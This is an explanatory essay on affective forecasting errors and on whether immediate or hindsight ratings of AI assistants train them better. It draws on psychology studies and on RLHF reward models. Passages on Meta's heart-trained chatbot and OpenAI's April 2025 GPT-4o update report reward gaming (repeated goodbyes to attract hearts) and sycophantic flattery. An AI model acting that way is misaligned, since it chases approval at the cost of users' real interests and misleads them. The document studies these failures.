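# Affective forecasting errors and the choice between immediate and hindsight ratings of AI assistants

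## What an approval rating measures and where a forecast enters it

Affective forecasting is predicting how a future event or choice will make one feel. People do it whenever they decide whether to marry, move house or change jobs, and psychologists have found that they make regular errors. They expect stronger or longer-lasting feelings than events bring (impact bias), give too much weight to whatever aspect of a choice has their attention (the focusing illusion), and expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will (projection bias). Kahneman and Sugden (2005) concluded that people systematically underestimate how far they will adapt to changed circumstances.

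Affective forecasting errors may matter for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude because companies train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. Most of these ratings are immediate approval, which a person gives during the conversation or right after it, before living with the result. A hindsight judgement is a rating of the same answer by someone who has seen or lived with what followed. If immediate approval rests partly on a guess about future feelings, and people guess wrongly in a consistent direction, training could build that error into the assistant, and hindsight judgements might do better.

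One example will serve throughout. A firm in another city offers a woman a job at higher pay, and she asks an assistant whether to take it. The assistant produces two answers. The "go" answer leans towards the move and is mostly about the extra income and the prospects of promotion. The "stay" answer leans against it, focusing on the friends she would leave and the time it takes to build a life in a new city. She has to rate both that evening, before she has resigned or moved.

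### Thumbs, comparisons and reward models

Chat programs commonly collect immediate approval in two ways. One is a pair of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which let a user mark a single answer as good or bad, though most people ignore them. The other is a comparison, in which the user sees two answers side by side and picks one. This choice is a preference label, a record that a rater preferred one answer to another.

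Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale for comparing two answers, which runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no tie option. Anthropic still reduced the eight points to a record of which answer won before training. The winning answer only has to be better than the one beside it, and both may be poor. According to Lambert, the method is attractive because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and because nobody can write down human preferences as a formula for a computer to maximise.

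To get from labels to training, developers usually build a reward model: a second model, trained on the ratings, that gives any new answer a score. The standard version rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice. In words, each answer has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another is its share of the two strengths added together. In symbols, for answers $i$ and $j$ with strengths $p_i$ and $p_j$,

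$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a model whose output can be any number, so developers write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the score. The formula then becomes

$$P(i > j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

The probability that the reward model gives to a rater preferring one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives the leader 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. During training, the model scores both answers in a labelled pair. The loss, which training minimizes, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two, in which case training shifts the model's scores to close the gap.

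If a hundred people with the woman's job offer compare the two answers and sixty choose "go", the best-fitting scores put "go" 0.41 points ahead. If the same hundred would split forty to sixty two years later, the best-fitting scores would then put "stay" 0.41 points ahead. Random slips do much less harm. If a tenth of raters hit the wrong button, a true split of eighty to twenty shows up as seventy-four to twenty-six. The leading answer's margin shrinks from 1.39 points to 1.05, but it still leads. An error that most raters make in the same direction can reverse the order, and the formula has no term that could separate a shared mistake from a shared preference.

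Developers then use the scores to train the assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the assistant writes responses to a prompt, the developers rate them against a set of reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Human ratings are only some of those signals. Current training also uses automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, and material that AI systems generate from a written specification of good behaviour, though *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, still describes human feedback as central. According to Lambert, the leading developers do not publish how they divide the work between human and machine judgements. Immediate approval presumably has the most influence where no automatic check exists,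 as with advice about a job in another city.

### Training on hearts

Meta has published an unusually full account of training on users' immediate reactions. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive one. They argued that the usual paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share ordinary users' priorities.

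Users hearted only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, so the team put together a million examples in which it had raised that share to 10%. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and whether the response received a heart. Because users had reacted to single messages, there were no pairs to compare as in Bradley-Terry training, and the team instead trained the model to estimate the probability of a heart. Ratings of single messages, such as thumbs, can train much the same kind of model as paired comparisons, with little loss of accuracy. In a side experiment on public data, Han and colleagues split paired comparisons into single answers marked good or bad, and a model trained on these predicted people's preferences only about 3% less accurately than one trained on the pairs.

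The team next trained three versions of the assistant with the same reward models for helpfulness and safety, but gave the heart model a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. These are relative increases, so 28% means going from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to about 128. The published intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every prompt as an independent trial even though one user can supply many.

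The assistant changed mostly in tone, becoming more cheerful. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Average scores on the helpfulness model fell by roughly 4% at the middle setting and 16% at the strongest. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and the strongest version learned this association. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the assistant said goodbye turn after turn. The heart model was also poor at telling factual responses from false ones.

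The team looked for a link to something longer-term. Among new users, a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds. These correlations are adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who arrive well disposed might both give hearts and come back. Coming back is also not a hindsight judgement, since a person can return every day to an assistant whose advice she would, on reflection, have done better without.

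OpenAI had trouble with a similar signal in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update's training had included thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, a fault called sycophancy, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI judged that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A small trial before release had not revealed the problem, because the users in it liked the model. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it has since said that it wants to measure long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

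In both cases, immediate approval diverges from other things developers care about, but neither case shows a forecasting error. A user who puts a heart on a warm farewell enjoyed it and may not have predicted anything.

### Four kinds of utility

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes several meanings of "utility", the economist's word for how good an outcome is for someone. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a choice, inferred from what people choose. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels moment by moment. Remembered utility is the person's later evaluation of the whole episode. Predicted utility is the person's belief beforehand about what the experience will be like, and an affective forecast is a statement of that belief.

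Their opening illustration is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally and the other shocks him each time he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he expects none and is indifferent between the two. The toasters have equal decision utility for him but different experienced utility, so an economist who watched only his choices would conclude that the shocks do not matter to him.

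People with ordinary memories can also make mistakes. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 volunteers held one hand in water at 14°C for sixty seconds. They held the other hand in 14°C water for sixty seconds, then kept it there for thirty more while the water gradually warmed to 15°C. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and some extra, yet 22 of the 32 chose to repeat the longer one. It had ended less painfully, and people's memories of an experience depend heavily on its worst and last moments and very little on its duration.

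Ratings of an assistant's answers fit this scheme loosely. The woman's pick of "go" over "stay" is closest to decision utility, although she is choosing between two pieces of advice and not yet between two cities. Any prediction she makes about how she would feel in the new city is predicted utility. A hindsight judgement two years later would be largely remembered utility. Neither rating measures her experienced utility, which would require asking her repeatedly how she felt while she was living there. Kahneman and colleagues caution that experienced utility is the right measure only where somebody has separately judged that how an outcome feels is what counts. If she moves to be near an ailing parent, a miserable year does not necessarily mean the advice was bad.

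### What one rating can contain

A single press of a button can carry quite different kinds of judgement, and they fail in different ways.

Part of a rating may reflect what the rater can already see. A programmer asks for a script, runs it, and gives a thumbs-up because it works. The woman may prefer the "go" answer because its tax arithmetic is correct, because it is clearly written, or because it complimented her on the offer. The compliment is a bad reason to prefer advice, but she is still reacting to something on the screen.

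Another part may be a factual forecast, a prediction of what will happen. Someone who approves an assistant's choice of flat because he expects it to be quiet has made one, and it may turn out wrong if his neighbour plays the drums. The woman's factual forecasts are about rents, whether the firm will stay solvent, and how often she will manage the train back.

A rating can also include an affective forecast, such as "I will be happy there." The woman may find the flat as quiet as promised and still be miserable in it. She may correctly predict her salary, her rent and her empty weekends but misjudge how much they will bother her by the second winter. Only this part of a rating is subject to impact bias, projection bias, or the focusing illusion as an error about feelings.

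Sharma and colleagues draw a related distinction in their study of Claude conversations, using the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might mislead her about the facts, so that she believes a living forest is degraded scrubland, or it might press her into a ranking of values that is not her own. She can rank the forest above jobs without predicting how she will feel, so this value judgement is not an affective forecast. But the two are easily confused in practice, because people often say "I would be unhappy without it" to mean "this matters to me", and the reverse.

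The distinction matters for any test of hindsight ratings, because people also learn over time whether their factual forecasts were right. The same study found about fifty cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, mostly to partners, relatives or love interests, and then came back expressing regrets such as "it wasn't me". Some may have misjudged how the recipient would react, which is a factual error. Others may have predicted the reaction well enough but misjudged how they would feel about sending words that weren't their own. Regret looks the same in both cases, so if hindsight judgements of an assistant's advice prove better than immediate approval, the improvement could come entirely from facts people learned in the meantime and not from correcting affective forecasting errors.

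Much of the rating in this field is also done by people who will not live with the result. A paid rater who compares the "go" and "stay" answers is forecasting a stranger's feelings about a move from a few lines of text. Her errors may differ from the user's. Projection bias, for instance, depends on a person's current state, and the rater did not have the user's bad day at the old job. She also cannot rate in hindsight unless somebody tells her how things went, which is why some researchers have tried showing raters a simulated outcome first. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers. Using a different person might reduce sycophancy, as there is less to gain from flattering someone who did not ask. For advice about a life, it also leaves the affective forecast to somebody who knows much less about the user.

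### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting hindsight judgements to beat immediate approval, on grounds of affective forecasting, runs as follows.

1. People mispredict their own feelings, and do so in a consistent direction.
2. Some ratings of AI assistants contain such predictions.
3. The errors are large enough, and uneven enough between answers, to change which answer people prefer.
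4. Later judgements of the same answers are freer of these errors.

There is plenty of psychological evidence that people mispredict their feelings, even about small matters. Kahneman and colleagues report two experiments in which participants could not predict how their liking for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or music would change over a week of repeated helpings. The evidence is weaker on how many ratings contain a prediction of feelings, which depends on what people use assistants for. A thumbs-up for working code contains no such prediction. Meta's hearts clustered in emotional companionship, recommendations and personal writing. A recommendation for a film or restaurant can lead users to imagine enjoying it, but nobody asked those users what they were thinking when they pressed the heart.

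Forecasting errors in a rating can also cancel out. If the woman overestimates the pleasure of the money and the pain of leaving her friends by the same amount, she prefers the same answer she would have preferred without those errors.

Hindsight ratings may replace errors of prediction with errors of memory. The volunteers who held their hands in cold water had lived through both trials, and most still chose to repeat the one with more pain. Hindsight ratings are also harder to train on. Han and colleagues found that their reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the live rate of hearts across ten versions of the assistant, but they caution that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to model. A heart is a response to one message, while how the woman feels about her move after two years depends on the advice and also on her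 new manager, her health and whom she met.

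## Impact bias: predicting stronger and longer feelings than follow

The woman with the job offer can easily imagine moving, losing the job after four months, and coming home unemployed. If this makes her mark down the "go" answer, her rating depends on how bad she thinks she would feel, and for how long. Psychologists have compared many such predictions with what people later report, and the predictions are usually too extreme. This is impact bias, and it affects hopes as well as fears. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of people who overestimate how much pleasure a new car will bring and might do better to spend the money on something else.

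### From an imagined event to a forecast

Gilbert and Wilson (2009), in *Why the brain talks to itself*, break a forecast into three stages. A person imagines the event, has a feeling in response to the imagined scene, and uses that feeling to predict how the real event would feel. The woman imagines the meeting in which she loses the new job, feels her stomach drop, and concludes that she would be miserable.

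People tend to imagine the beginning of an event. *Affective forecasting* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) uses blindness as an example. When people estimate how happy an incurably blind person is, they imagine going blind themselves instead of living as a blind person. Going blind is a catastrophe, but someone who has been blind for ten years presumably spends most of the day thinking about other things.

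To predict how they would feel later, people have to adjust their imagined first reaction. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) describes someone who asks himself how he would feel a week after losing his job. He imagines the moment he gets the news, then allows for the week that has passed. People generally adjust too little, so their forecast for a week later stays too close to their forecast for the first day, when feelings are usually strongest.

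Gilbert and colleagues list other reasons people overestimate their future feelings. People may picture the wrong version of the event or hold a mistaken theory about what makes people happy. They may exaggerate to motivate themselves, like a student who tells herself that failing an algebra test would ruin her life so that she will go to the library instead of the party. They also tend to forget what else will be going on in their lives, an error that psychologists call focalism and that is closely related to the focusing illusion. All of these can inflate predictions about both good and bad events.

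Immune neglect, the paper's main subject, applies only to bad events. People are good at talking themselves out of disappointment. After a rejection, for example, they may decide that they never really wanted the job or that the interviewer was a fool. Gilbert and colleagues call these habits the psychological immune system. Most of it has to work unnoticed, because an excuse stops being comforting once a person recognizes it as one. People therefore overlook it when they predict their own feelings. They may expect the misery to fade with time, but they don't expect their own rationalizing to reduce it.

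### Breakups, tenure and an election

Gilbert and colleagues ran six studies, three of them on events outside the laboratory. In one, 194 students who had never been through a breakup predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and their average prediction was 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who had been through a breakup, recently or longer ago, rated their current happiness at 5.4 or 5.5, about the same as the 5.3 that the 194 gave for their own current happiness. Predictions about a new relationship were accurate. Single students predicted a rating of 5.8 six months into one, and students in relationships reported between 5.7 and 5.9.

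Gilbert and colleagues point out a weakness in the breakup comparison, which is that many people who have been through a breakup chose it, while the students who were predicting may have imagined their partner leaving them. The next study therefore used an event that nobody wants, being refused tenure. American universities decide after some years whether to give a junior professor tenure, a permanent post, and those they refuse usually have to leave. Gilbert and colleagues wrote to current assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin, and to former ones whom the university had considered for tenure in the previous ten years. They got replies from 33 current assistant professors, 47 people who had received tenure and 20 who had not.

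The 33 forecasters predicted that over the first five years they would average 5.9 with tenure and 3.4 without it, a gap of 2.5 points. Among people within five years of the decision, those with tenure reported 5.2 and those without it 4.7, a gap about a fifth as large. For years six to ten, the forecasters expected a gap of 0.7 and the real one was 0.6. They expected to get over a refusal eventually, but they thought it would take longer than it did.

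Only seven of the people denied tenure were within five years of the decision. That is too few to show that a refusal does little harm, and on a rough calculation from the published averages, a true gap of around two points would also fit the data. The overestimate of misery was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce an error this large about one time in twenty-five). The people who replied may also differ from those who made the predictions. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that the assistant professors who most dread a refusal might work hardest to avoid one, so those denied tenure are disproportionately people who minded less.

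To get round this, they followed the same people through the 1994 election for governor of Texas. They questioned 57 voters outside a polling station and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost to George Bush, had predicted that their happiness would be 4.1 a month after a loss, but they reported 5.3, slightly higher than their 5.0 on election day. Bush's supporters had predicted their own happiness fairly accurately. Richards's supporters also came to think better of Bush. They had rated him 2.9 out of 7 as a prospective governor and expected to think the same of him a month after he won, but by then they rated him 3.6, although he had not yet taken office. The study is very small, but it comes closer than anything else in the paper to observing people reinterpret a bad outcome.

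Across the three studies, Gilbert and colleagues found a moderate overestimate for bad events (an effect of about 0.4, measured as a correlation) and almost none for good ones (between 0.02 and 0.12). Immune neglect predicts this difference, but they acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the bad events were bigger than the good ones.

### Setbacks that are easy to explain away

If people leave coping out of their forecasts, they should also fail to notice when coping will be easy. Gilbert and colleagues tested this by staging a job rejection. Female students at the University of Texas applied for a $25 job trying out products and answered interview questions through a microphone for business students in the next room. Some heard that one business student would make the decision, and the questions they answered had only modest relevance to the job. The others heard that three business students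 would judge them independently and reject them only if all three agreed, and each of their questions came with an explanation of why it mattered. Half of the applicants predicted how they would feel immediately after a rejection and ten minutes later. Then all the applicants received a rejection letter.

The table shows changes in happiness from the start of the session, on a ten-point scale, for the 39 women who both predicted and reported their feelings.

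| | Panel of three | One business student |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, right after the letter | −2.11 | −2.10 |
| Reported, right after the letter | −0.68 | −0.40 |
| Predicted, ten minutes later | −2.00 | −1.90 |
| Reported, ten minutes later | −1.26 | 0.00 |

After ten minutes, the mood of the women rejected by one student had returned to its starting level, while the mood of those rejected by the panel was still more than a point below. The opinion of one person who wanted to know why you picked your major is easier to dismiss than that of three people who agreed without consulting each other. The women had predicted almost the same disappointment in both cases. Another 39 women, who made no predictions, reported much the same feelings, so predicting doesn't seem to have affected the reports.

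The evidence here is strong that people overestimated their disappointment, but weaker that they failed to predict a difference between the two rejections. The two groups had not predicted any difference, and their feelings differed significantly after ten minutes (p = 0.018), but a direct test of whether fairness affected real feelings more than predicted ones was not significant.

Two companion experiments gave similar results. In one, students with a high opinion of themselves were told they had a mundane personality, and felt better five minutes later if the verdict came from a computer program than if it came from two experienced clinicians. Predictions did not differ reliably between the two sources. But only five of these students heard the verdict from the clinicians. In the other experiment, women read a newspaper story about a baby who died when a playpen collapsed. They were less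 upset if the parents and babysitter had been careless and could be blamed than if they had not, but women who only predicted their reactions expected both versions to upset them equally. Just 29 women read the full story. All three experiments showed the same pattern, but each gives it rather weak support.

### Changeable choices and lost bets

Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, studied choices that people can still undo. Photography students chose which of their prints to keep, and only some could change their minds afterwards. Students predicted that this would make no difference to how much they liked their prints, but those who could change their minds ended up liking them less. In later experiments, they found that being able to change a choice interferes with the mental processes that normally make people content with it, and that most participants wanted the option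 anyway. Presumably people look for the good points of a print they have to keep, but go on comparing it with others if they can still swap it.

Many people refuse a coin toss that would win or lose them the same amount of money. The usual explanation, loss aversion, is that losing a sum hurts more than winning it pleases. In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006) report two gambling studies in which participants expected a loss to affect them more than an equal gain. When they gambled, their losses affected them less than they had expected. They had underestimated how readily they would explain a loss away and overestimated how much they would dwell on it. Kermer and colleagues concluded that the difference between losses and gains lies more in people's forecasts than in their feelings.

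A later review by Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) partly supports them. It reports, from this work and a later study, that how happy people are after wins and losses is unrelated to how loss-averse they were when they chose. These findings come from small bets, though, and it is unclear how far they apply to losses as large as a job or a house.

### How the question might create the error

In most of this research, psychologists ask people to imagine an event and predict how they will feel "in general" afterwards. They then compare these predictions with how the same people, or a different group, say they feel in general after living through the event.

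Suppose a psychologist asks the woman with the job offer to imagine that the new firm has let her go, and to predict how happy she will be in general three months later. Because she has just been thinking about losing the job, she answers as if asked how she will feel about losing it, and says 3 out of 7. The firm does let her go. Three months later the psychologist phones and asks how happy she is in general, without mentioning the job. She is thinking about her sister's visit and says 5. She appears to have overestimated her unhappiness by two points, but if the psychologist had asked how she felt about losing the job, she might well have said 3, as she predicted.

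Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that a good part of impact bias arises because people answer a different question from the one the psychologist meant, and may answer it correctly. In focalism, by contrast, a person understands that the question is about her general mood but answers wrongly because she expects the event to dominate her mood.

Gilbert and colleagues anticipated a similar objection in 1998. They argued that people's failure to realise how seldom they will think about an event is a real feature of how they predict, not a result of the psychologist's wording. In their laboratory studies, they also measured feelings within minutes, when nobody could have forgotten the event. But they did not test how people understood the question, which Levine and colleagues later did.

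Three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, Levine and colleagues asked students how they would feel just after a victory for Barack Obama. Some students predicted how happy they would feel in general, others how happy they would feel about Obama's election. The two questions drew nearly identical predictions. On a nine-point scale, Obama's supporters predicted 7.4 and 7.5, and supporters of his opponent, John McCain, predicted 3.0 and 3.1. In the days after the election, students who reported their general happiness gave more moderate answers than they had predicted, and the McCain supporters among them were far less unhappy than they had expected. Reports of happiness about Obama's victory closely matched the predictions, though Obama's supporters were slightly happier than predicted.

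Predicted and reported feelings correlated at 0.89 when the later question mentioned the election and at 0.30 when it didn't. The higher correlation makes the students' forecasts look better than they were, because it pools students on both sides, who were bound to react in opposite ways. A student who guessed her feelings only from which side she was on would have done quite well.

Levine and colleagues then asked a new group of students how they had understood the question about general happiness. Depending on how the options were worded, 75% or 81% said they had taken it to be about their feelings towards the election result. These students also predicted stronger feelings than those who had read it as intended.

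In the most useful test, students predicted how happy they would be in general in the week after getting a psychology grade that was lower than they expected. Levine and colleagues first asked some of them how happy they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. After answering these questions, a student would see that the standard question, which came next, was about happiness in general. Most students did get a lower grade than they expected. Those who had received only the standard question predicted a happiness of 4.4 and reported 6.4, while those who had also received the two extra questions predicted 5.4 and reported 6.0. Clearing up the wording removed about two thirds of the error, but the rest was still statistically significant.

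Levine and colleagues combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. They measured the overestimate in each as a standardised difference, the gap between predicted and reported feelings divided by the typical spread of people's answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The average overestimate was 0.55. It was 0.80 when researchers asked about general feelings after a delay, and close to zero when they asked about feelings towards the event itself as soon as it happened.

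### Wilson and Gilbert's reply

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, accused Levine and colleagues of leaving out studies that contradicted them, classifying the others badly, combining conditions that researchers had designed to have opposite effects, and recording some results in the wrong direction. They also offered other explanations for the experiments. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, answered each point and reported how Wilson and Gilbert's corrections affected their estimates. A dash means they gave no corrected figure.

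| How researchers asked about the actual feelings | Levine and colleagues | Wilson and Gilbert |
|---|---|---|
| In general, after a delay | 0.80 | – |
| In general, immediately | 0.16 | – |
| About the event, after a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| About the event, immediately | −0.01 | 0.50, or 0.35 without the disputed studies |

The bottom two rows rest on seven studies each, so a few decisions about individual studies change them a lot. One of those studies compared students' predictions for a spring break holiday with their feelings about it. Levine and colleagues treated the holiday as a good event, which means that predicting too much irritation counts as predicting too little pleasure. If students expect both more fun and more irritation than they get, the two exaggerations then cancel out. Wilson and Gilbert counted the holiday as a good event for the pleasant feelings and a bad one for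 the unpleasant feelings, so both exaggerations added to the bias. This seems the more sensible reading of impact bias. Levine and colleagues objected that Wilson and Gilbert had applied the rule to this study alone, and that applying it throughout would have reversed some of the best-known findings in the field.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as "immediately". In the study of the newspaper story, readers answered two questions about how well written it was before they reported their feelings. Levine and colleagues counted that as a delay, which Wilson and Gilbert thought absurd, since the readers must still have been thinking about the dead child. So Levine and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a story about a child's death. People who read only a summary predicted that the full story would leave them feeling bad at a level of 4.9 on a nine-point scale. Those who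 read the full story gave 4.3 if they reported their feelings at once, 3.4 if they first answered the two questions about the writing, and 2.9 if they first watched a neutral two-minute video.

Feelings about a story evidently fade very quickly, so a study that waits even two minutes can find a large overestimate where an immediate report would show a small one. Levine and colleagues describe the gap between 4.9 and 4.3 as not significant, but it would be significant without their correction for making several comparisons at once. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a modest overestimate of immediate feelings.

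The job rejection study also fits poorly with the position of Levine and colleagues, who list it among the studies with a delay. The women in it reported their happiness on a short questionnaire as soon as they had read the letter. Their happiness had dropped by about half a point, although they had predicted a drop of two.

Wilson and Gilbert suggested that focalism might itself cause people to misread the question, because people who expect an event to matter a lot will naturally assume a question is about that event. Levine and colleagues tested this and have the better evidence. Students who rated the election as more important were no more likely to misread the question, and the two extra questions about grades did not make students expect to think about their grades any less.

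### Which claims survive

Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness. Levine and colleagues found this themselves, even when they made the question clear. The Happier Lives Institute also says, in a more recent overview, that people often overestimate how much future events will affect their happiness. The typical error is probably well below the 0.80 that the standard method produces. The exam study is the best guide to how far below, though it is one study of students at one university.

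Researchers disagree about whether people also overestimate how strongly they will feel while thinking about the event. The average error for immediate feelings about an event is either zero or moderate, depending on whose coding one accepts. Levine and colleagues suspect that people mostly misjudge how often and for how long they will have these feelings. The woman may correctly predict how much it will hurt to think about the lost job but misjudge how often she will think about it.

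This dispute largely doesn't affect the differences that people failed to predict. In the rejection study, both groups answered the same questions in the same words, so a misreading could not explain why a rejection by one student turned out easier to bear than a rejection by three. The photography study is even less open to the objection, because students predicted how much they would like their prints and then rated how much they did. Levine and colleagues left it out of their calculations because liking a picture is not an emotional state. Kermer and colleagues' gambling studies are more open to the objection, because their questions were about general feelings after a delay.

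Levine and colleagues also question whether people should base decisions on general happiness. Years after a child's death, parents may be about as happy on an ordinary day as they were before. But they will still feel intense distress whenever they think of the death, and nobody would tell them they can be careless with their other children. If decisions should be based on the peak of a feeling, people who predict the peak accurately may choose well even if they misjudge how long the feeling will last.

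### Cautious and reversible advice

These findings have a consequence for ratings of AI assistants, though this is an inference because none of the studies involved rating advice.

Suppose the woman thinks there is a 30% chance that the move will fail. She predicts that a failure would make her 4 points less happy, on a ten-point scale, over the following year. In fact she would cope, and it would cost her 1.5 points. An answer that steers her away from the move saves her from that risk. When she rates the answer, the protection is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points to her. In the life she would actually lead, it is worth 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. She gives the answer 0.75 points too much credit. In general, if a setback has probability $p$, and people predict a loss of $L_f$ and experience a loss of $L_e$, they overrate an answer that prevents it by

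$$p\,(L_f - L_e).$$

That may be enough to put the wrong answer ahead, depending on how close the two answers were and whether she also exaggerates something on the other side, such as her regret at turning the job down.

The job-rejection study suggests that the overrating should be largest for advice that spares users a setback they could blame on someone's poor judgement. People recover fastest from such setbacks, and they don't expect this. The women's forecasts for ten minutes after the letter were too gloomy by 1.9 points when one student had turned them down, but by only about 0.7 points when the panel had. Advice not to send a story to a magazine, or not to ask somebody out, protects users from this kind of setback. A user may give a thumbs-up to an answer that finds good reasons to wait, even though she would have got over the rejection within days.

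An assistant might also suggest a way to keep options open, such as asking for a year's unpaid leave and renting out her flat, so that the woman can come back if the move goes badly. Gilbert and Ebert's results suggest that she will like this answer, and that she may settle less happily in the new city because her old job is still waiting for her. But unlike the option to swap a photograph, the option to return has practical value, for example if the new firm goes bankrupt. The forecasting error affects only the part of her rating that depends on how content she expects to be, and it gives no reason to think that the advice is bad overall.

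Paid raters probably make the same mistakes when they predict how a user will feel. The Happier Lives Institute's point about blindness is about predicting other people's feelings, and a rater who imagines a stranger losing a job will also tend to picture the day of the bad news. If most raters exaggerate in the same direction, a reward model trained on their choices will score cautious, reversible advice somewhat too highly.

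A hindsight judgement might not correct this, depending on how a developer asks for it. If the woman moves, loses the job and is asked two years later whether "go" was good advice, the question will remind her of the lost job. On Levine and colleagues' evidence, she may then feel about as bad as she originally predicted and mark the advice down, although she has been content for most of the two years. Her later rating would then agree with her first one. If the developer instead asks how happy she is in general, her answer will show that she has recovered, but it will also reflect everything else that has happened to her since.

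In two cases in this research, people's opinion of something they could no longer change improved in a way they had not foreseen. Ann Richards's supporters came to think better of Bush, and photography students who could not swap their prints liked them more than students who could. If immune neglect does make hindsight ratings of advice differ from immediate approval, the difference will most likely appear where users followed the advice and could not reverse what they had done.

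## The focusing illusion: overweighting what is in view

The woman's offer letter lists a salary but not how long she would spend on the train to the new office or how often she would see her friends. If she judges the move with the letter in front of her, she will probably give the money more weight than it would have in her life. This is the focusing illusion, and it can make a forecast wrong even when every fact in it is right. It is one source of impact bias, because a person who gives one change too much weight will overestimate how much it will affect their feelings.

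*Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (Schkade and Kahneman, 1998) defines the focusing illusion as the tendency to give too much weight to the part we are attending to when we judge a whole. Someone who imagines being blind, using a wheelchair or winning the lottery thinks about the blindness, the wheelchair or the money, while someone who has lived that life for a while mostly thinks about everyday things such as lunch and gossip.

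Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students how often people with paraplegia are in good and bad moods. Students who had never known a person with paraplegia guessed a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32%. Students with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 20% bad and 53% good. These students had presumably seen that person doing ordinary things.

### The same facts with different weights

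Suppose that how good an option seems is a weighted sum of how satisfied a person would be with each aspect of it. If $x_k$ is satisfaction with aspect $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight it receives, with the weights adding up to 1, then

$$V = \sum_k w_k x_k.$$

The weights while judging, $w_k^J$, need not match the weights while living, $w_k^L$. To compare moving with staying, only the differences between them matter. If $d_k$ is how much more satisfied the woman would be with aspect $k$ after moving, the gap she judges and the gap she would live with are

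$$G_J = \sum_k w_k^J d_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad G_L = \sum_k w_k^L d_k.$$

Suppose moving would make her 4 points more satisfied with her income, 2 points less satisfied with her commute and 3 points less satisfied with her friendships. She predicts all three changes correctly, but her attention is on the salary.

| | Difference if she moves | Weight while judging | Weight while living |
|---|---|---|---|
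| Income | +4 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Commute | −2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Friends | −3 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Weighted total | | +2.0 | −1.0 |

That evening, moving looks better by two points, but once she lives there, it is worse by one. If friends always get twice as much weight as the commute, moving looks better whenever income gets more than 40% of the weight. If the new city were better on income, friends and commute, no change of weights could reverse her preference, so the illusion can cause this kind of reversal only when an option is better in some ways and worse in others.

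The weights are a simplification. A noisy street can wear someone down even if she rarely thinks about it, so the share of attention an aspect of her life receives is only a rough guide to how much it affects her. People also can't observe the weights in their own lives, so researchers have to infer them by comparing people in different circumstances.

An assistant's answer also affects how much weight the woman gives each factor. The "go" answer is mostly about pay and promotion, so it keeps income in view. If she also reads the "stay" answer, her friends come into view. With weights of 0.45 for income, 0.50 for friends and 0.05 for the commute, moving leads by only 0.2 points. Reading two answers with different emphases would help her, though neither mentions the commute.

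Ending an answer by telling her to consider other factors may not help much with that. Schkade and Kahneman cite research in which people estimated how likely various causes were to stop a car from starting. People gave more weight to causes that a list named than to causes grouped as "other". They were judging facts rather than feelings, so what an answer leaves out could distort both what the woman expects to happen and how she expects to feel about it.

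### Would you be happier in California?

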